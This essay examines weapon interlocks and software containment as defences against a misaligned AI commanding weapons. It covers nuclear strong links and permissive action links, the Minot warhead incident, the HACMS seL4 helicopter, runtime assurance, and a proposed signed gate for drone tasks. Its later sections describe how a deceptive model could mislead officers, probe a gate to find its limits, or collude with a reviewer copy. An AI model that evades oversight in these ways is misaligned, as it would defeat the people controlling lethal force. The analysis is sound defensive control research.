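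In a modern warhead, a barrier shields the parts needed for a detonation from stray electricity, such as lightning. Electricity can pass through the barrier only at switches called strong links. Each strong link closes only when it receives one particular pattern of long and short pulses, and locks up if it receives any other. The warhead also contains weak links, which are parts it needs to detonate that fail early in a crash or fire. A weak link should fail before the strong links or the barrier do, so that the weapon can no longer detonate by the time its protection fails.

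Each firing system has two independent strong links. One responds to a signal of human intent, which the weapon is not allowed to store, so a person has to enter it. The other usually takes its signal from sensors that detect a real delivery. In a ballistic missile's warhead, for example, accelerometers can distinguish leaving and re-entering the atmosphere from a ride in a truck. Engineers expect a single strong link to fail in about one accident in a thousand. Both would fail in about one in a million, which is the Pentagon's limit for accidents, provided that whatever breaks one link doesn't also break the other.

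These devices wouldn't do much against a misaligned model. Lightning is unlikely to produce the right pattern of pulses, but a model that could order a normal launch would also supply the normal signals. It would be more like a rogue officer than an accident, and the Pentagon guards against rogue officers with a separate set of measures called use control.

### Locks against people

A permissive action link prevents a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found nuclear bombs ready for use on allied aircraft, with one young US sentry to stop a pilot who decided to take off. President Kennedy ordered locks in 1962. Commanders objected, fearing that the locks would reduce readiness, but later realised that they could safely spread locked weapons across more bases. The programme in Europe still took until about 1976. Later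 versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

Not every nuclear weapon has a permissive action link inside it. Crews of land-based missiles, submarines and heavy bombers depend on a code sent to them with the President's order.

The two-person rule requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. For land-based missiles the rule extends to whole crews, because a launch needs "launch votes" from two of them. After a code has enabled the missile, the two officers in a launch centre cast one vote by turning their keys and switches at the same moment. Several crews can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

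Wiese quotes an officer's claim that there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". In most situations the missile complex has no connection to outside computers, so a model on a headquarters network would normally have no way to cast a vote.

### The dispute over eight zeros

A code adds no security if anyone at the lock can find it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a campaigner against nuclear weapons, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at 00000000 for years because it worried more about delay than about an unauthorised launch. After press reports in 2013, Congress asked whether this was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military denied ever having used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

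Blair (2015) replied with the military's own documents. A Minuteman manual from 1973 shows the panel's eight wheels at zero and lists this as their normal setting. The launch checklist includes turning the switch but not changing the wheels. A revised manual from 1978 adds a step for entering an unlock code. Blair also quoted the official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, which describes removing the enabling code from the launch centres and making crews wait for a code sent with the launch order.

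Blair has the stronger case, because the official history concedes that until 1977 crews could enable their missiles without anything from outside. They still had to turn their keys together. The denial might be accurate on a narrow reading, since the manual describes normal conditions and not a launch.

According to Blair, crews had long slept on duty in breach of the two-person rule. The command made the change because it wanted to save money with fewer crews and let one officer nap, which required hardware to replace the second officer's check. The code made up for a procedure that had weakened without outsiders noticing.

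### Six warheads nobody was looking for

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana carrying six nuclear warheads on cruise missiles that were supposed to be unarmed, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. Kristensen writes in *The Minot Investigations* that the Air Force lost track of the warheads for 36 hours. Nothing suggests that any of them came close to detonating.

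The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to paperwork. Minot planned to send two racks of missiles without warheads. Staff then swapped one rack for another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews worked from, which still listed the old rack with its warheads.

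Four groups at Minot should have checked the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed them, the crew chief at the aircraft, and the aircrew. The first check should take about 45 minutes, but the towing crew began hitching up its vehicle while that check was under way. Signs and orange cones had once marked racks without warheads, but Minot had come to use only a sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed handover with serial numbers for bomber weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* recounts that an officer from the aircrew then looked at only one of the two racks, the one without warheads. The aircraft sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

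If each of the four groups had independently missed one error in ten, all four would have missed the same error once in 10,000 times. But their checks weren't independent. The board thought the crews may have skipped their checks because they believed no nuclear weapons were involved. It also found that crews elsewhere were confused about the rules, and that some didn't think "verify" meant physically looking. Four groups that all trust the same work sheet aren't much better than one. The Barksdale crew caught the error by examining the missiles.

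### What governments have promised about AI

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

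The sentence doesn't define control, and neither side can check whether the other keeps to it. It is also narrower than the promise the United States, Britain and France made in 2022 to keep humans involved in actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear use as well as carrying it out. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements still have to turn the principle into working safeguards.

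Congress addressed the subject a month after the Lima meeting, in Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It covers how weapons function, how crews confirm that an order is genuine, and the "positive human actions" needed to carry out a President's decision. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* lists its official title as a "Sense of Congress", so it is closer to a declaration than a ban. Encode, a campaign group that helped to shape the text, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but leaves the final authorisation to people.

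Little has been added since. The Federation of American Scientists' overview of the nuclear provisions in the following year's act, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, lists none on AI. The Senate committee's pending bill would ban AI from any decision to launch but, according to Arms Control Today, omits Senator Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

AI is moving into the work that comes before the decision. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes Pentagon plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats that analysts might miss. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was working on software to reduce false missile tracks by judging an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi sees benefits, since faulty equipment has caused several false alarms and AI might recognise a failing sensor. But she worries that software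 could detect a launch correctly and still misjudge whether it is an attack. These tools may well be narrow programs rather than frontier models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to re-examine its safeguards with AI in mind.

### Master arm switches and fuzes

Conventional weapons have simpler locks. A combat aircraft has a master arm switch, and while it is off, pulling the trigger releases nothing. The fire inhibit key on an Aegis ship does a similar job. But on a remotely flown aircraft, the crew's switch is on the ground, and the aircraft receives the switch's position as a message. A model that can send that message can arm the aircraft with one more command.

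The US safety standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, guards against accidents by requiring at least two independent safety features, each released by a different physical condition. At least one of those conditions must come from the launch or what follows it. An artillery shell's fuze typically arms only after the shock of firing and then the spin of flight. Dropping the shell might produce a similar shock, but not the spin. The standard also limits the chance of a fuze arming before the launch sequence starts to one in a million.

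A fuze is harder to design for a small drone, because the drone takes off gently and doesn't spin. The fuze might use height, airspeed, distance or time instead. If those readings come from the flight computer, faulty or hostile software could supply false ones, so the fuze needs its own sensors. Even a perfect fuze would only confirm that the drone had taken off, so it wouldn't stop a drone that a misaligned model had sent on a mission.

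Manufacturers publish little about locks on small drones, and practice varies, so the table gives only a general picture. "Military" means a purpose-built attack drone, and "improvised" means a commercial or hobby-type drone carrying an added charge.

| Lock | Military | Improvised | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuze with two physical conditions | Usually | Often missing, though some newer kits include electronic safeties | No help if the launch is normal |
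| Arming command from the operator | Usually, through software | Often, by radio | Helps if the model can't send the command |
| Code from outside the unit | None publicly known | None publicly known | Helps if the model can't read the code |
| Agreement of two people | By procedure, if at all | A pilot may have a spotter, but the drone doesn't need both | Helps if the two have different information |

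Any of these drones could carry a coded lock made from a small secure chip and a switch that physically breaks the firing circuit, both old technology. The lock would have to sit between the drone's computer and the warhead, with no way for the computer to close the switch itself.

### Two officers and one false picture

A coded lock can confirm that an order came from an authorized person, but not that the order was justified. If a model has persuaded two officers that a school is a naval headquarters, both will enter their codes in good faith.

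Nuclear forces have faced this problem for decades, because a false warning could lead a President to give a valid order to launch. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars detect the missile some minutes later, so the same fault is unlikely to cause a false warning in both.

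The officers of 1979 could compare the warning with separate feeds, but software that combines those feeds into one assessment could remove that check. A misaligned model that produced the only summary would need to mislead officers on just one screen, and automation bias would make them more likely to believe it. Keeping the raw feeds on a separate path, and requiring officers to look at them before the summary, would take some time but preserve the check.

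The same applies to drones and conventional strikes. The second officer's agreement counts only if that officer has at least one piece of recent evidence that the model did not choose, summarise or transmit, such as live video straight from a drone, an image the officer ordered personally, or a radio report from a soldier who can see the place. At Minab, a second officer with the same database would have seen the same military building, while one with a current photograph would have seen a painted wall and a sports field. Like the depot sergeant, the officer also needs a line to the commander that the command software doesn't run.

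How much a second officer helps depends on how many deceptions the model needs. Suppose a model submits ten false targets to obtain unlawful strikes, and an officer misses a false target half the time. One officer would approve all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. Two officers with separate evidence would both miss a given target a quarter of the time and approve all ten about once in a million attempts. If the second officer sees only what the first sees, the figure stays near one in 1,000. These figures assume that officers judge each target afresh, since an officer who has stopped checking would approve all ten.

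Locks protect best against a model that needs many separate releases, where one suspicious officer can start an inquiry. They protect least against a single false warning that leads to one enormous decision, because the model would have to succeed only once and the people deciding might have only a few minutes.

### What locks on mass-produced drones would cost

Nobody appears to have published a price for a coded lock on a small drone. Suppose, as a guess, that it adds $50 to a drone costing $500. On 100,000 drones that comes to $5 million, enough to buy 10,000 more. A front-line commander would notice that loss, but $50 would be negligible on a reusable aircraft costing $500,000. Testing would cost more than the parts, as would the organisation needed to create, distribute and change the codes. The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command manage codes for a few hundred land-based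 missiles, whereas Ukraine alone built more than a million small drones in 2024.

Speed is a bigger problem. If two officers need 20 seconds to look at each target and send a code, 100 drones would take them 33 minutes, longer than a half-hour battery lasts. Ten pairs of officers could finish in a little over three minutes, but then the swarm needs twenty people and loses much of its purpose. Interceptors that have seconds to act couldn't wait for a code, so they would need something like the Phalanx arrangement, a physical switch that the crew sets in advance.

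Some nuclear locks let one code open a whole group of weapons, which suggests a compromise. A commander could unlock six drones at once, and a clock inside each lock could close it again after fifteen minutes. The translator's mistake of writing "fifty" for "fifteen" would then have been harmless. This would still be standing authority, but hardware would limit it. A geographic limit would be less reliable, because drones often get their position from satellite signals that an enemy can fake.

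Unlock codes are short enough to send over a poor link. Blair remarks that a nuclear launch order, including the unlock code, is the length of a tweet. But the link has to work when the code is needed. If a drone needs its code just before it attacks, an enemy can disarm a whole fleet by jamming it. Units under heavy jamming would therefore want to unlock their drones before take-off, after which only a preset time limit could revoke permission to attack. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which both sides in Ukraine now use, avoid this problem because the cable can't be jammed, but its length limits their range.

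Armies have a selfish reason to pay for locks, since an enemy who captures a locked drone can't easily use its warhead. That may be enough to justify locks on large reusable drones and long-range missiles, which are also the weapons that a misaligned model would most want. It probably won't be enough for $500 drones that a unit launches within minutes of receiving them. The codes would have to come from people and from equipment that the command software can't read. If the model that writes the drones' tasks could also look up their codes, the locks would give about as little protection as a code of eight zeros.

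## The HACMS helicopter: containing software that cannot be trusted

Engineers can keep a weapon's codes away from a model only if they can stop one program from reading another's memory. In the 2010s, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took on a harder version of that problem with its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which set out to build aircraft that would keep flying safely after an attacker had taken over part of their software. The attackers were people, but software isolation that can contain an expert hacker might also contain a misaligned model.

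### Two aircraft and a team of attackers

The project that rebuilt the aircraft cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. It included Boeing, the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the software firm Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian researchers behind seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls all access to a computer's memory and hardware). The team began with a commercial quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

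A Red Team of professional hackers had access to the designs and source code. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team easily took over the original quadcopter and broke into the original helicopter within an hour. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers, the hackers could have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked.

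Each aircraft has a flight computer, which moves the controls, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground station and runs the camera. The helicopter's original mission software was a single large program running on Linux, so a weakness in one part exposed the rest. The team divided it into compartments that run on the seL4 kernel. A component can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a "capability", a permission that the kernel stores and checks.

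The camera software kept its own copy of Linux, and the engineers assumed it was hostile. They gave it a narrow channel for sending data to a trusted component and no direct route to the flight computer. Commands from the ground had to pass through an encryption component, which forwarded only properly authenticated ones.

Boeing's own engineers did most of this work, in stages. They first put the old software unchanged into one compartment, which added no security, then split it across several compartments and rewrote the software in the critical ones. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the Red Team then spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter and failed. Even when given full control of the camera compartment, the team could not get out of it.

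In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight over Arizona, with people on board. One attack came from a compromised USB device. Another started in the camera software and tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. The attackers compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

### What the engineers proved and what they only tested

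A proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the ones somebody tested. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of C do exactly what a formal specification describes. Further proofs show that a component can't alter data without permission or gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it. A computer checks every step of these proofs. The evidence for the rest of the aircraft was weaker.

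| Part of the system | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Machine-checked proofs, down to the machine code on one processor family |
| Set-up of the compartments | Proofs for the permissions and for one type of communication link |
| Encryption and mission software | A programming language that prevents memory errors, plus testing |
| Network software | Careful engineering in ordinary C |
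| Operating system on the helicopter's flight computer | No formal proof, but the mission computer shields it from outside |
| Camera software | None needed, since the design assumes it is hostile |
| Whole aircraft | An informal security argument and the Red Team's attacks |

DARPA blurs these differences when it describes the team as rewriting about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods", and the hackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment. The team did much of the rewriting in Ivory, a language that rules out crashes and memory errors but does not show that a program does the right thing. The guarantee about the compartment also depends on assumptions that no proof about software can cover, such as the processor working as its manual describes.

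Heiser (2026), whose university group develops the kernel, writes in *seL4* that several gaps remain. The proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and they don't rule out timing leaks, in which software in one compartment works out another's secrets from how long operations take. These leaks matter for a compartment holding weapon codes, because a model might need to learn only one short number.

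### Cost and later use

The original proof of the kernel took 11 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which is why nobody proves a whole battle-management system correct. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* estimates that building on the finished kernel costs less than traditional testing, because each new aircraft reuses the proof.

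AI could make proofs cheaper. In *LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for Real-World Verification* (2026), a small model proved just over half of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimated in July that proving everything in seL4 with existing AI agents would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model usage. The original proof would have cost $2.2 million at an assumed $200,000 a person-year, so the saving was modest, though it has probably grown since.

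Writing proofs is one of the safer jobs to give a model that may be misaligned, because a small program checks every step, whoever wrote it, and rejects any that are invalid. The specification is the weak point, because a model that also wrote the specification could rigorously prove that the software does the wrong thing. People therefore have to write the specification themselves, or at least read it.

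DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In 2021 it invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded. Heiser reports that seL4 now runs in national security systems and in electric cars from the Chinese maker NIO. But adoption has been slow because the kernel lacks a file system, networking and device drivers. Most successful users have worked closely with its creators or hired several of their graduates. According to *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), the verified autopilot from HACMS did not catch on widely.

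### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Compartments can't help when the untrusted software has to fly the aircraft. For that case, engineers use runtime assurance, the subject of a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A monitor watches the aircraft and the commands from its main controller, which may be a person or a neural network. If a command would cause the aircraft to break a limit, a simpler backup controller changes or replaces that command.

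The method makes no assumptions about the main controller, so engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup. They don't have to repeat this work when the main controller changes, which would suit a military that replaces its models every few months.

The monitor must act before the vehicle reaches the limit, while there is still time to recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything but is no longer safe. The monitor therefore repeatedly checks whether the backup could still save the vehicle, and switches control to the backup just before it would be too late.

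The best-known example in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, while his instructor was still shouting at him over the radio.

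Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, which probably explains the difference. Either is a strong record, since flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground is usually fatal and had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Navy is about to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

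Unlike an unconscious student, a misaligned model might be trying to crash. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer comparison, tests in September 2024 in which a pilot deliberately tried to fly a modified F-16 through an invisible fence and past altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. As the jet neared a limit, a monitor gradually mixed its own commands into the pilot's until, at the fence, it had nearly full control. The jet stayed within every limit, and the system passed all 14 test points.

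The monitor enforced the acceleration limit slightly less exactly, and the jet exceeded it by fractions of a g because the designers had used a simplified model of how fast the jet responds. Limits on a weapon need a margin for such errors, so a no-attack zone around a village should be larger than the village.

Pilots can override Auto GCAS, and the pilot in the 2024 tests could switch the monitor off. This makes sense for a person who can see outside the aircraft, but an AI model should have no way to override the monitor that checks it.

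### A gate between the model and the drones

HACMS trusted whoever held the ground station's keys. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, and they saw no straightforward remedy if an attacker took over that user's identity. A language model that writes orders in command software is on the trusted side of the system. Its orders would arrive well formed and properly encrypted, and the helicopter would obey them. Containing the model means moving the boundary so that the model is on the untrusted side, where HACMS put the camera software.

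The design below is hypothetical and borrows from HACMS and runtime assurance. It uses the earlier example, in which a commander orders six drones to spend fifteen minutes searching a valley for missile launchers.

1. **Limits.** Before the operation, staff write down the permitted area, the latest end time, the permitted target types, and the total number of drones and attacks. A senior officer signs the list.
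2. **Proposal.** The model turns the commander's words into a draft task. It runs in its own compartment, and its only outgoing channel leads to the gate. It has no keys and can't contact a drone.
3. **Gate.** A small runtime monitor, like the one described earlier for Lattice tasks and with no AI in it, blocks any draft outside the signed limits.
4. **Approval.** Ordinary code draws the task on a map. An officer checks it and signs it with a secret key stored on a card. The signature is a number calculated from the key and the exact text of the task, so changing "fifteen" to "fifty" afterwards would make it invalid.
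5. **Drone.** Each drone checks the signatures from the officer and the gate, rejects a task it has already carried out, and uses its own clock to end its permission to attack.
6. **Log.** Every draft, rejection and approval goes to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes, and that the model can't reach.

The drone itself has to check signatures, because if only the command software did, a model that found another way to send the drone a message could bypass the check.

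| Part | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Model's compartment | Orders sent straight to drones; theft of keys; edited logs | A bad draft |
| Gate | An attack in the village; a fifty-minute task; "vehicle" as a target type; sixty drones instead of six | The wrong valley, if it is inside the permitted area |
| Officer's signature | Forged or altered orders; attacks that nobody approved | An order that deceives the officer, or that the officer signs unread |
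| Expiry | Drones that keep hunting after losing their link | Harm within the fifteen minutes |
| Log | Nothing at the time, but it can expose a pattern later | A single bad strike |

The gate has to check the total number of drones across all tasks. Otherwise a model could stay within a limit of six drones per task but use many more by proposing a hundred tasks. Keeping a running total makes the gate slightly more complicated than a list of comparisons.

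The gate could still be small. By Heiser's rule, a gate whose specification was a tenth the size of seL4's would take about 1% of the effort to prove correct, or about six weeks of one person's time. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the display, the drone's software and the management of keys. But a system such as Lattice already stores orders as records with fixed fields, which are easy for a gate to read. Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, so the gate's checks on time and area would turn an existing rule into code.

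Runtime assurance also needs a safe action to fall back on. An F-16 can pull up, and a drone looking for launchers can hold its fire. A ship with an incoming missile seconds away has no safe fallback, so the gate works only for attacks that can wait for a signature.

### When two checks share a fault

Putting an officer behind the gate appears to make the system much safer. If the gate and the officer each miss 1% of bad orders, and their misses are independent, both would miss 0.01% of them, or 100 in a million.

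Now suppose a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as an outdated map that both rely on. Both checks then miss the same 0.1% of bad orders. Each check also misses another 0.9% on its own, and those separate misses overlap on 0.0081% of bad orders. The total that gets past both checks is about 0.11%, eleven times the first figure. The table gives the result for other shares.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Bad orders that pass both checks, per million |
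|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1% | 198 |
| 10% | 1,081 |
| 90% | 9,001 |

At a 10% share, a third check that relied on the same map would stop only about 80 more of the 1,081, while replacing the map for one of the checks would stop nearly 1,000. Money is therefore much better spent on a separate source of information than on another reviewer. For the gate, that means getting the no-attack zones from a source other than the database the model uses.

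A model that checks its own work ranks near the bottom of the table. The copy that reviews an order has the same training as the copy that wrote it, so it tends to make the same mistakes. If 90% of those mistakes are shared, the review catches only about a tenth of what the gate alone would have missed. Starting the reviewer fresh helps a little, since copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better without the preceding task. The reviewer should see the order and the raw evidence but not the first copy's explanation, because explanations of this kind misled Anthropic's monitor.

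The risk from a deceptive model is higher than any row in the table shows, because the calculation assumes that misses are random, while such a model would choose orders likely to pass. If 10,000 harmful orders are possible and the two checks together stop 99.99% of them, one still passes, and the model has to find only that one. If the reviewer is a copy of the model with the same hidden aim, it may approve a harmful order on purpose.

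The gate can make the search harder by telling the model only that a draft failed, not why. After, say, three failures in an hour, it could stop accepting drafts until a person has read the log. This would annoy officers when the model has only misread the map, but they could read the reason themselves and correct the mistake. Without such a rule, the model could use the gate to learn exactly where the limits are.

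### Limits that nobody can write down

The most serious objection to this approach is that software can enforce only limits that somebody can write down precisely, and nobody can do that for "lawful military target". Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A permanently abandoned launcher may not qualify, while a school used as a firing position may. Even if an object qualifies, the commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The gate can check that a task contains the word "launcher", but not that the object to be attacked is a launcher.

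Heiser accepts that nobody can prove that a specification contains everything people expect from it, because those expectations are informal. HACMS avoided this problem by treating every authorised order as legitimate.

The gate would probably have allowed the strike on the Minab school. The strike was presumably within the permitted area and hours, the database listed the school as a military building, and the school was one target among many.

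However, some useful substitutes are easy to write as rules. A gate can't recognise a school, but it can require a photograph of the target taken in the past month, from a source the model doesn't control. An officer would then have had to sign the Minab order with a current picture of the school beside it. Staff could ignore the database's warnings, but the gate would hold the order until someone supplied the picture. Commanders would want emergency exceptions. Each would need its own signature, or the rule would soon become another warning that people click through.

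The gate's other limits don't depend on the law. A reliable cap on numbers, area and time does more to reduce the risk of losing control of weapons than a judgement about each target, because a few drones whose permission soon expires can't be used to hold power.

That protection weakens as the permission grows. If a command wants to strike 1,000 targets a day across a whole country, its limits have to allow that, and a misaligned model could fill the quota with the wrong targets. Staff could instead issue hundreds of small permissions, each covering one valley or airfield and each with its own expiry and signature, but this would take up much of the time the model was supposed to save.
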